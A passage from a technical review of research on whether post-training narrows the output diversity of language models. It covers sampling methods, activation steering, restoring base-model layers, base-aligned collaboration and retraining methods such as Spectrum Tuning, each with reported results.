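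The reanalysis makes a convincing case that these data don't show min-p to be better. For the question of recovery, the comparison between temperatures matters more than the comparison between samplers. Tripling the temperature didn't make the stories noticeably more varied to human readers under any of the three samplers. This evidence is weak because each entry in the table is based on a single set of three texts, but it comes from human judgments rather than embeddings.

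A newer method removes the cutoff's dependence on temperature. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, sort the model's raw scores from highest to lowest, l₁, l₂ and so on, and look for the steepest drop, giving more weight to drops near the top. The sampler keeps the first k tokens, where k is the position i that maximizes

(l_i − l_{i+1}) / (i × R),

and R is the distance between the highest and lowest scores. (A backup rule prevents k from collapsing to 1 when all the scores are nearly equal.) Temperature stretches or shrinks every gap by the same factor, so it can't move the cutoff.

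A language-model judge compared an aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama's responses to creative-writing prompts with those the same model writes when it always picks the most likely token.

| Sampler | Win rate at temperature 1 | Win rate at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| Min-p | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Min-k | 58.6% | 53.6% |

Min-k still won 52.8% at a temperature of 10. In 200 pairs, human raters preferred min-k 75 times and the closest rival method 67 times, which is not a significant difference.

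These results show that high temperatures need not produce nonsense, but again they concern the quality of single texts. The formula also gives reason to doubt that min-k would recover suppressed openings. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a gap of 4.6 between the top two scores. Because of the weighting, the gap between the second and third would have to exceed 9.2 to move the cutoff past the second token. Without that gap, or a still larger one further down, min-k keeps only the favourite, whatever the temperature. A sampler uses only the tokens' probabilities, which don't distinguish the start of a good story that raters found unfamiliar from the start of a line of gibberish, so a rule strict enough to block the gibberish will often block the story too.

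### Fifty answers from each model

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of repeated sampling. The researchers gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended prompts, based on real requests to chatbots, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

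They then tried min-p, with m = 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Extreme repetition was less common, but 81% of the similarities were still above 0.7 and 61.2% were above 0.8. The paper describes these as shares of answer pairs, though the captions suggest that both sets of figures are shares of per-prompt averages. If so, the share of prompts averaging above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%, a modest improvement.

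Two answers to the same prompt can have a similarity above 0.8 even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that unrelated prompts set a low baseline for similarity, since any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and a format. Using the original answers from 43 of the models, they measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent repetition therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but not all of it, because the share of pairs above 0.8 under min-p was still two to three times higher than among answers with different ideas.

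The metaphors about time illustrate that repetition. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters in the models' answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors from the 43 models, 90.2% of the answers compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving or something similar. The answers contained 144 different comparisons in all, or 78 after excluding one model that answered every request with a brainstormed list. In a newer set of 15 commercial models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

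This tail appeared at a temperature of 1 in reply to a plain request, so the thief and candle metaphors are rare but not lost, at least not from every model. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether each model has its own tail, and in the newer set most of the rare metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several to choose from.

The two teams also disagreed about what the min-p result implies. An earlier version of *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that more general solutions were needed in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is not evidence about other interventions, especially when that sampler had never been shown to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues now call changes to sampling an important part of the solution. They say training is another, partly because users shouldn't have to choose the sampling settings themselves.

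To show that a change at the time of use can work, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor without changing the sampler. For example, they told the model to avoid what most language models would write. Embedding measures of diversity rose substantially. Among answers that could be assigned to an idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and more answers could not be assigned to an idea. The new requests clearly made the most common idea less dominant, but they may have added more new phrasing than new ideas.

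### Whether failure is evidence of loss

A diversity score can't show whether higher temperatures bring back the missing stories, because varied gibberish can also raise it. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) uses precision and recall, which come closer. Precision is the share of a model's output that would be plausible under a reference distribution, such as human-written stories. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model's output covers. Gibberish lowers precision and doesn't raise recall, however varied it is.

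Their explanation of why raising the temperature has limited benefit starts with a model that imitates its reference perfectly except at two positions. It gives some good tokens too little probability at one position, and gives a little probability to tokens that are never acceptable at the other. Raising the temperature corrects the first error but worsens the second. Recall can rise at first, but then falls as more texts contain an unacceptable token. The second error gets worse when acceptable tokens make up a smaller share of the vocabulary.

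In an artificial task, where small models wrote out multiplications, recall followed this curve and eventually dropped to zero. For stories and computer programs, recall improved little or not at all before it declined. This was true of stories even though they should tolerate higher temperatures better than programs. Verine and colleagues estimated that the most plausible next tokens, those making up 90% of the probability, amount to about 4% of the vocabulary in stories and 0.03% in programs. They conclude that a model must first learn broad coverage of human writing in training, after which the user can lower the temperature to gain precision.

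The story experiments used models that had not undergone preference optimization. One was a 1-billion-parameter base model that the researchers had trained further on human stories, and its recall at a temperature of 1 was only 8.9%. If raising the temperature fails to widen the range of a model like that, then its failure to widen the range of an aligned model isn't evidence that alignment destroyed diversity.

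Zhang and colleagues had two aligned models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write poems at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, using direct requests, plain lists and verbalized sampling. For both models, verbalized sampling balanced diversity and quality better than the other two methods across this range, and combining it with a change in temperature improved the balance further. The models could therefore still produce texts that direct requests missed at these temperatures. Changing the prompt can bring out these texts because it changes the model's probabilities, which temperature can only flatten or sharpen.

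If post-training had only applied a temperature below 1 to each token, raising the temperature would reverse it exactly, and the base model's stories would return with their grammar intact. The poor results at high temperatures are evidence against so simple a change. They do not show whether the missing stories are rare because of a few early choices or because the model now assigns them low probability from beginning to end.

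One could separate those cases without sampling, by taking good stories written by the base model and computing the probability that the aligned model gives each successive token. If a story is improbable at two or three early choices but has ordinary probabilities after that, the obstacle is at the opening, and a better prompt might overcome it. If the aligned model gives the story much lower probability than the base model does throughout, changing a few choices would not restore it. The results would still need careful interpretation, because each token's probability depends on the preceding text, and an aligned model may continue an unusual story well even if it would never have started it.

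## Steering activations and restoring base-model weights

Prompts and samplers leave the network unchanged, but researchers have also tried altering its computation. Some methods adjust the aligned model's own activations and weights, while others bring in weights or words from the base model. Only methods that take nothing from the base model can show that variety was suppressed rather than lost.

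### How activation steering works

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a vector of several thousand numbers, its hidden state or activation, and passes it on to the next layer. Activation steering adds a vector to these states while the model writes. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, describe the standard procedure. Researchers collect N pairs of contrasting texts, x⁺ and x⁻, such as a surprising and a conventional opening for a story. They run each text through the model, record the hidden state h at the last token in a chosen layer, and average the differences:

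v = (1/N) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)].

Features that both sets of texts share, such as their language, mostly cancel out, so v mainly reflects the contrast. During generation, each new state h becomes

h + λv,

where λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the other way.

Unlike a higher temperature, steering can make one kind of text more likely without raising the probability of every unlikely token. But the steering vector v is the same for every sample, so it moves all of a model's stories in the same direction and doesn't in itself make them differ more from each other. Deshpande and colleagues steered two open models towards toxic, sycophantic, invented or unfaithful answers and found that stronger steering made the wording of the answers less varied. A vector for creativity might do better if it moves the model to a point where more continuations are plausible.

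### CreativityNeuro

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared activation steering with its own method, which rescales some of the model's weights. This method needs only ten creative instructions and ten ordinary ones. One of the six instruction sets contrasts "Surprise me" with "Be precise", and another contrasts a request for a first line that makes the reader question reality with a request for a typical beginning.

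The method first scores every weight. A weight W_ij multiplies input j and adds the result to output i, so its importance for a set of prompts is

S_ij = |W_ij| × (size of input j, summed over all tokens in the prompts).

In each layer, the method selects the fraction ρ of weights with the highest scores on the creative prompts, excluding any that are also in the top fraction for the ordinary prompts. It then multiplies the selected weights by 1 + α. The researchers tried values of ρ from 1% to 20% and of α from 0.01 to 2. A weight has the same size under both sets of prompts, so only a difference in its input's activity can put it in one group and not the other. In effect, the method amplifies connections from parts of the network that are more active after "Surprise me" than after "Be precise", without taking anything from the base model.

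The researchers tested six aligned Llama, Qwen and Phi models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The main test was the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid words. The table gives average percentiles relative to 9,297 people who took the test.

| Method | Material it uses | Human percentile |
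|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Creative example prompts | 87.9 |
| Activation steering | Creative and ordinary prompts | 87.8 |
| Activation steering | High- and low-scoring word lists | 93.9 |
| CreativityNeuro | Creative and ordinary prompts | 94.1 |

Steering matched CreativityNeuro only when the steering vector came from scored answers to the same test. The researchers also chose each model's settings by its score on this test. For CreativityNeuro they chose from at least 96 combinations, so its result is probably somewhat inflated.

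A high score doesn't rule out mode collapse, because a model that always gave the same excellent list would score well. Repetition across lists is better evidence of collapse. Without intervention, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and "quasar" and "xylophone" were among them in all three model families. Steering reduced this share to 18.9%, and CreativityNeuro reduced it to 15.3%. Vocabulary entropy rose by 0.40 with steering and 0.59 with CreativityNeuro, which makes the effective number of words about 1.5 and 1.8 times as large, respectively.

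To test whether the gains carried over to longer answers, Schapiro and colleagues recruited 720 people to rate answers to two other tasks. One task asked for unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick, and the other asked for a game-show challenge. Each person rated five answers from an unmodified model and five from a modified one, without knowing which were which. CreativityNeuro raised the originality of the uses by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and their surprise by 0.43. For the game-show challenges, it raised originality by 0.40 and creativity by 0.24. Activation steering didn't reliably improve the ratings on either task.

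The steering vector came from lists of unrelated nouns, so it may have captured the ability to name unrelated words, which is little help in thinking of uses for a brick. A vector built from inventive uses or stories might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

The raters also found CreativityNeuro's suggestions less useful. One of the highest-rated was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages and gluing in strips of wood. Even in the unmodified models, more original uses tended to be less useful (a correlation of −0.49), so the method may just move the models along an existing trade-off between originality and usefulness. When Schapiro and colleagues combined originality, surprise and usefulness in one measure, the improvement was 15% and not statistically significant. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.1 percentage points. Excluding weights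 important for that test made the drop slightly larger, which suggests that the same weights serve both creativity and general knowledge.

On these longer tasks, the variety of the answers changed much less than one might expect from the ratings. CreativityNeuro reduced the average similarity between a model's answers by 2.4% for the uses and 5.5% for the game-show challenges, while steering reduced it by 6.6% and 3.0%. Steering made the uses more varied than CreativityNeuro did, but raters did not find them reliably more original.

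### Pushing parallel answers apart

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single vector with one for each answer. The model generates N answers in parallel. At every token, the method takes their hidden states h₁ to h_N from one layer and adds a different vector vᵢ to each, choosing the vectors so that the new states point in different directions.

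The measure of difference is the volume of the box whose edges are the new states. For two answers, this is the area of a parallelogram, which is zero when both states point the same way. If the columns of the matrices H and V are the states and the added vectors, the task is to

maximize det[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)], subject to VᵀV = αI.

The constraint gives all the added vectors the same length, √α, and keeps them at right angles to each other. Matrices made of such vectors form a Stiefel manifold. Finding the best vectors at every token would take too long, so Zhu and colleagues use a single step that comes within about 2% of the best value in 3% of the time. If two answers have identical states, the best vectors turn those states 45 degrees apart at the stronger of the paper's two settings.

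The experiments covered research ideas and software tests, not fiction, and used models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. For the research ideas, another language model rated "fluency", which combines the number of ideas with their variety, out of ten. These are the scores at the stronger setting.

| Model | Temperature 0.2, plain | Temperature 0.2, steered | Temperature 1, plain | Temperature 1, steered |
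|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 2.68 | 5.09 | 5.42 | 5.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.27 | 4.04 | 5.41 | 5.60 |

Steering produces the largest gains at a temperature of 0.2, where sampling has already removed most of the variety. Even with those gains, the steered models score below unsteered ones at a temperature of 1. Steering mostly compensates for the low temperature, and it adds little at the ordinary temperature of 1.

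The gains look larger in software testing. Steering a small Qwen model at a temperature of 1 raised the share of a program's lines covered by twenty of its tests from 60% to 91%. But it also raised the coverage of a single test from 57% to 82%, and the share of tests without syntax errors from 18% to 72%, so most of the improvement came from better individual tests rather than greater differences between them.

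### Old stories or new ones

The Stiefel method starts from random directions at right angles to all the current states. Nothing in the method steers towards what the base model wrote, so any variety it adds could be new rather than recovered.

Random noise alone can have a similar effect. In *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026) had five aligned models of up to nine billion parameters write very short Arabic stories for children's reading tests. They added random numbers to the models' hidden states and made them smaller as each story went on. The stories became more varied in all the Arabic-centred models, with little loss of quality. Because the noise contains no plots, good stories that appear this way count as suppressed. However, the noise also contains no information about what post-training removed, so these may be stories that the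 base model hardly ever wrote.

Steering an aligned model along a well-chosen direction might make it behave more like its base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction associated with the assistant's persona from two aligned models and added it to the hidden states of their base models. When completing sentences about themselves, the base models then more often described themselves as helpful kinds of people and less often mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. The direction therefore already had a related meaning before post-training. Steering an aligned model the opposite way might restore other voices, though the base-model experiment tested self-descriptions and not fiction.

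Neither CreativityNeuro nor the Stiefel and noise experiments included a base model for comparison. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) offers a suitable design. In it, base and aligned models continue the words "Once upon a time", and a language-model judge labels eight features of each story, including its genre, location and main character's name. The labels varied much less for aligned models than for base models in both the Llama and Qwen families.

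Adding a steered model to that comparison would show which features return as well as how many. For example, if the base model often sets its stories at sea and the aligned model almost never does, steering has recovered this part of the base model's range only if the sea stories come back.

The comparison would also have to exclude the base model's failures. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) sorted answers from the base and aligned versions of a three-billion-parameter model into groups. The largest group typically held 38% of the base model's answers and 97% of the aligned model's, but the base model's answers were far worse.

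### Restoring layers of the base model

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) restores base-model weights directly, overwriting several consecutive layers of an aligned model with the corresponding layers from its base model and leaving the rest unchanged. A model with about 30 layers has several hundred possible blocks of consecutive layers, so generating and judging stories for each one would take a lot of compute.

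The researchers therefore chose the layers with a simpler task. In each of forty prompts, they asked the model for only a random digit or letter within a range, such as an integer from 0 to 5. The answer is a single token, so they could read the probability of each possible answer directly from the model without sampling. Quality is the total probability of the valid answers. Diversity is the entropy of the valid answers' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. For six digits, it ranges from 0, when one digit is certain, to log 6, or about 1.79, when all six are equally likely.

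For each model, they picked the block with the highest diversity among those that kept at least 90% of the aligned model's quality. Counting from zero, this meant layers 12 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B and 17 to 27 of Gemma 2 9B. They compared the result with weight averaging, which mixes the two models throughout:

new weight = α × base weight + (1 − α) × aligned weight.

They chose α with the same digits and letters.

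The creative tests used the poem, story and joke prompts from the work on verbalized sampling, with 32 texts per prompt and min-p sampling at a temperature of 1. The table shows semantic diversity before and after restoring the layers.

| Task | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| Poems | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Stories | 0.27 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.39 (at temperature 1.5) | 0.29 → 0.36 |

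Restoring layers raised diversity by 42.5% on average and lowered quality, as scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 2.1%. Weight averaging raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%, though it did better than restoring layers on Qwen's jokes. In the paper, Qwen's story scores at a temperature of 1 are identical to its poem scores, which looks like a copying error, so the table gives the story scores from a run at a higher temperature. The error probably has little effect on the average. Qwen's jokes affect it more, because their diversity doubled from a very low starting point.

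The paper's examples suggest that the restored variety is fairly conventional. Asked for a joke three times, the aligned Llama model gave the same one each time, about Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. With restored layers, it gave that joke once, one about a fake noodle (an impasta) and one about atoms making everything up. The aligned model's three stories were all about a curious girl named Luna. The restored model produced stories about a mysterious stranger, a sea captain and a curious girl named Emily who, like Luna, lives in a small village among rolling hills. One poem from each model includes the line "In twilight's hush, where shadows play".

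### What restored layers can show

When some layers are restored to their base-model weights, the aligned model's unchanged layers can turn the more varied states they receive into more varied stories, so post-training hasn't destroyed that ability. The success of restoration doesn't show that the replaced layers had kept their range, because their new weights come from the base model.

The experiment gives better evidence of where the narrowing happens. As a control, the researchers restored the same number of layers at the beginning or end of each network. They tested each version on factual questions with many right answers, such as naming a US national park, and measured the share of right answers that appeared in 128 attempts. For Llama, the share was 20% without restoration, 20% with early layers restored, 27% with late layers and 46% with the chosen middle block. Gemma followed a similar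 pattern. Together with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the collapse is in the weights, these results suggest that the middle layers matter most, at least for these questions.

Qwen's control results are hard to interpret. The chosen block is the last 16 of the model's 28 layers, so the late-layer control should be the same model. Yet the paper reports that 98% of the chosen version's answers were correct, compared with only 70% of the control's. The important layers also depend on the intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, CreativityNeuro needed the last 26 of 32 layers for its full effect on word lists, whereas restoration used only six.

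Two further experiments would strengthen the case. One would add random noise of the same size to the chosen layers, since Khalid and colleagues found that noise alone can increase variety. If noise worked as well as restoring the base model's weights, the effect would not be specific to those weights. The other would put the aligned model's middle layers into the base model. If the base model's stories then became repetitive, those layers would be enough to cause the narrowing.

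Zhang, Wang and Soh also combined restoration with verbalized sampling, prompting the model for four answers at a time. The comparison is useful because prompting, unlike restoration, adds nothing from the base model. The table gives the percentage of right answers each version found in 128 attempts.

| Version | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, direct request | 20.4 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
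| Aligned, verbalized sampling | 36.5 | 24.8 | 19.2 |
| Restored layers, direct request | 46.1 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Restored layers, verbalized sampling | 64.3 | 31.7 | 36.3 |

For Qwen, the prompt alone did slightly better than restoring layers. For Llama and Gemma, it achieved about 60% and 45% of the gain from restoring layers. The aligned weights therefore still held a good part of the missing range on these questions. The remaining difference could be a loss, or a better prompt might close it. The study didn't make this comparison for stories, and it didn't score the base models, so it can't show how far restoring layers closed the original gap.

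### Writing with both models at once

Another method leaves both sets of weights intact and alternates between the two models within one text. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called BACo. A simple rule, called a router, determines which model supplies each token, switching only between words. In the best version, the aligned model supplies punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model supplies the token if the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold, which means that several continuations are plausible. Otherwise, the aligned model supplies it. With a higher threshold, more of the text comes from the base model.

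In ten answers to open-ended requests from real chatbot users, the base Llama 3 8B model gave 8.1 distinct ones and the aligned model gave 2.6. However, a reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.3 for quality and the aligned model's at 7.6. Wang and colleagues report that combining the two models improved diversity and quality together by 21.3% over the best competing methods. Four expert annotators judged the combined answers more varied than the aligned model's in 79% of comparisons on the NoveltyBench prompts and 64% on the chatbot requests, and also rated them higher for quality.

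A control experiment compared the base–aligned pair with two aligned models using the same router. The researchers varied each method's settings and measured the area under its curve of diversity against quality, where a larger area means better trade-offs. On NoveltyBench, the base–aligned pair scored 0.474, but the two aligned models scored only 0.014. Switching between the base and aligned models at random scored 0.451, although more of its variety was in the wording. Having a base model in the pair mattered far more than the rule for when to use it, so the added variety is not evidence that the aligned model had kept the base model's range.

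The benefit is less certain for stories. Wang and colleagues found more varied plot turns and emotional arcs at similar quality. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) ran BACo on the same collection of story prompts with other models. Semantic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.35 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but it fell from 0.31 to 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.40 to 0.27 for Qwen3 8B. Llama's Vendi score rose from 2.9 to 3.5, however, so whether BACo appears to increase diversity can depend on the measure.

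In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the base model contributed most at the start of a text, when a story's characters and setting are usually still undecided, and less as the text went on. The aligned model could then continue from an opening it might rarely have written itself. Because the base model supplied part of that opening, the result shows that the aligned model can be steered, but not whether it could have produced the opening on its own.

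## Retraining, and instructions that no longer work

A model that keeps writing the same story may still write a different one when told to. If that instruction also stops working, training has changed more than what the model writes by default. Dierking and colleagues produced this kind of damage on purpose and then reversed most of it with further training. Recovery through retraining is harder to interpret than recovery through a new prompt, because the training data may teach the model something it had never learned.

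### Training a model toward one side

The experiments use 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the two answers reflect different attitudes to uncertainty. The questions cover six such value dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

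They then tested the models on questions left out of training. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose each side's answer when told to follow that side's values. It counted as recognised only if the model matched both descriptions to the right answers.

Averaged over the twelve copies, SFT raised the share of questions on which Llama chose the trained side by default from 50% to 100%. The share of steerable questions fell from 88% to 0.9%, and the share of recognised questions fell from 76% to 11%. By the end, the models gave the trained answer whichever side the instruction named.

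The DPO runs show that a narrow default doesn't have to come with this loss. In all of them, the model ended up taking the trained side by default almost every time. With a strong KL penalty (β = 2), more than 80% of questions were still steerable, but with β = 0.05 fewer than 25% were. Slocum and colleagues give a range of typical values for β that includes 0.05.

After RLHF, the model took the trained side by default 52% of the time with the strongest penalty and 92% with the weakest. Disagreement among raters did little to lower this rate. Under the weakest penalty, it was still 93% when a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side, and it fell to 70% only when 45% did. Reward models trained on the 75–25 split preferred the majority's answer on nearly every question, so most of the minority's influence was lost before RLHF began.

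### Choosing an answer and writing one

All of this training used multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues also removed the two options and had the models answer in their own words. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, with 7 for fully following the instruction and 4 for favouring neither side. The table shows Llama's ratings over the course of SFT.

| Updates | Steerable multiple-choice questions | Free-form rating when told to take the untrained side |
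|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the models almost never chose the untrained side's answer from a list, but they could still argue for that side, though less firmly than before. GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its free-form steerability until the last two checkpoints. The decline in free-form answers comes later and is smaller, but it matters more for fiction, because the model has to write a story rather than choose between two finished ones.

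Under RLHF, free-form steerability depended more on training length than on the strength of the penalty. It fell from 6.28 to between 4.3 and 5.5, and the runs with the weakest penalty ended with some of the highest scores. Those runs also produced many malformed answers, which the ratings exclude, so the comparison between penalties is rough.

### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues call it a "can't" failure when the model doesn't recognise the requested answer, and a "won't" failure when it recognises the answer but gives the other one. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the requested answer, which suggests a "can't" failure.

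The recognition test may overestimate how much the models had forgotten. It presents the same kind of choice as the training did, so a strong habit of picking the trained side would cause failures even in a model that could still distinguish the two sides. Random guessing would match both descriptions correctly on a quarter of the questions, but the final Llama models did so on only 11%. In free-form answers, they could still express the opposing view to some extent. Many of the "can't" failures may therefore be specific to multiple choice.

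Recognition also isn't strictly necessary for steering. In a second experiment, the researchers used survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Before any of this training, Llama followed both instructions on 46% of these questions but recognised both sides' answers on only 13%. So on at least a third of the questions, it followed the instructions but failed the recognition test.

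### Retraining on recognition

To test whether the loss could be reversed, Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions. The untrained side's answer was correct half the time, so always choosing the trained side no longer worked. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on questions left out of training, and they ended at 94% and 95%. By default, the models still chose the trained side 90% of the time on average, though one of the twelve did so on only 35% of questions.

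Free-form steerability also recovered. Averaged over instructions toward both sides, it had fallen from 6.28 to 5.85, and it rose to 6.63 after recognition training. However, these ratings exclude the roughly 13% of free-form answers that were unusable.

Under a strict definition, an ability that returns only with new training data was lost. But the retraining included no questions about work or family, and steerability still rose to 94% on work and 93% on family, so the models can't have memorised those matches. Either they had kept much of what they needed, or they quickly learned a general skill of matching answers to descriptions.

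The survey experiment gives some support to the second possibility. After one-sided training and then recognition training, Llama recognised both sides on 64% of the political questions and followed both instructions on 66%, well above its original scores of 13% and 46%. One-sided training can't have removed an ability that the original model didn't show. The improvement over the original scores must be either new learning or an ability that the original prompts had failed to bring out.

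Dierking and colleagues add that their recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so practice on one may carry over to the other. Similar wording can matter a great deal in retraining. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget the names of fictional authors. The models recovered the names more reliably after further training on questions in the same form about different authors than after training on other questions about the forgotten authors.

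### From values to stories

A choice between two values is a poor model of creative range in some respects. Steering a model from individualism to its opposite means reversing a judgment it has learned to make. But a model that stops writing about a woman named Elara has thousands of other stories to choose from, and it can write about a shipwreck without reversing any such judgment. An instruction to do so may well still work after training that would destroy steerability on value questions.

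The training signal in the SFT runs was also stronger than raters are likely to supply for fiction, because the same side was right every time. Raters' preference for familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues measured it, is much closer to a 55–45 split than to unanimity.

The comparison is still useful because typicality bias also pushes in the same direction across many prompts. If training repeatedly rewards the more familiar of two stories, a model could learn to favour familiarity in general, just as the models in these experiments applied a value to topics they had never trained on. It might then write a conventional story even when asked for a strange one. Researchers could test this by training models toward familiar stories and asking them for specific unfamiliar ones at each checkpoint.

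### Steerability in released models

Released models show a similar but milder loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and aligned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each prompt described a task and gave some examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and the model had to predict the next answer. To do well, it had to adapt to that person rather than predict what most people would say.

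The aligned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what preference optimization trains for. On eight tests of general ability, again with examples in the prompt, the aligned versions did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. So the aligned versions could still learn from examples, but had trouble when the examples called for an unusual answer.

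The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization. It also measures prediction, and a model that predicts one person's opinions poorly might still write in that person's style when asked.

### Training a model to cover a range

Sorensen and colleagues also developed a training method, Spectrum Tuning, to restore this flexibility. It uses more than 40 data sources in which many outputs are acceptable, including survey answers, random numbers and poems in a given format. Each training text describes a task, then lists many outputs in random order. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the description.

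The order of the text matters because the model must predict the first output from the description alone. It does best by spreading its probability over every output that would fit. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting that spread to the examples it has already seen. Ordinary SFT with one target answer per prompt provides no comparable incentive to spread probability across different answers.

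The researchers tested the result on 22 tasks whose answers a program can check. They drew 100 samples per task and counted the distinct valid ones. The table shows averages over the three model families.

| Version | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Aligned | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base weights | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning from aligned weights | 33.4 | 45.2 |

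The base models score badly without examples because fewer than a fifth of their outputs are valid. With examples, they produce more than twice as many distinct valid outputs as the aligned models.

The last row matters most for recovery because the method started from aligned weights. It more than doubled the number of distinct valid outputs, matching the base models' best score. Restoring layers also raises diversity, but it needs layers from the base model, while this method needed only the aligned weights and suitable training. Post-training's changes to those weights therefore did not make it very hard for the model to produce a wide range of outputs again.

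That doesn't settle whether the range was still there. The training used about 38,800 texts, enough to teach a model a good deal. The data presumably didn't contain most of the answers to the 22 tests, so many of those answers must have come from what the models already knew, but the tendency to spread probability over them could be new. With a tenth as much data, models trained from base weights averaged 21.8 distinct valid outputs from a description alone. Sorensen and colleagues don't report the same run from aligned weights, so there is no way to compare how quickly the two kinds of model learn.

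The count treats any two different strings as distinct, which would be too generous for stories. A test with human annotators used a stricter standard, with a trained classifier to identify duplicate answers. It compared versions of Gemma on open-ended chat prompts. On the NoveltyBench prompts, the Spectrum-tuned version gave more distinct valid answers than either the base or the aligned version. On a second set of prompts, it did only about as well as the base version, perhaps because it often ignored requirements such as a five-word limit.

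### Matching the variety of human answers

Spectrum Tuning teaches a model to cover many kinds of distribution. With enough data, ordinary SFT can also match the variety of one particular group of people, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The study measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If answer a has probability p(a), this is

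C = Σ p(a)².

The collision ratio R divides the model's C by that of the people it should resemble. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as they do. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than they are, which the study calls over-dispersion. Long texts almost never match exactly, so the study replaces exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1. C then becomes the average similarity between answers, which is close to one minus semantic diversity.

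Imperfect training can leave R either above or below 1. Suppose 60% of people choose one ending for a story and 40% choose another, while a model chooses each half the time. The people's C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and the model's is 0.50, so R is 0.96 and the model is slightly too varied. If the model instead chose the first ending 70% of the time, it would still be 10 percentage points from the human split, but its C would be 0.58 and R would be 1.12.

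The researchers trained four small aligned models on answers from three large opinion surveys, telling the model each respondent's demographic group. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the median away from 1, as it did for the model that began near 1, which rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling again.

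Before training on human solutions, the two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied in structure than those of human programmers, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The models' median ratios on these programming problems ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 is the human level. Training moved all four models closer to 1.

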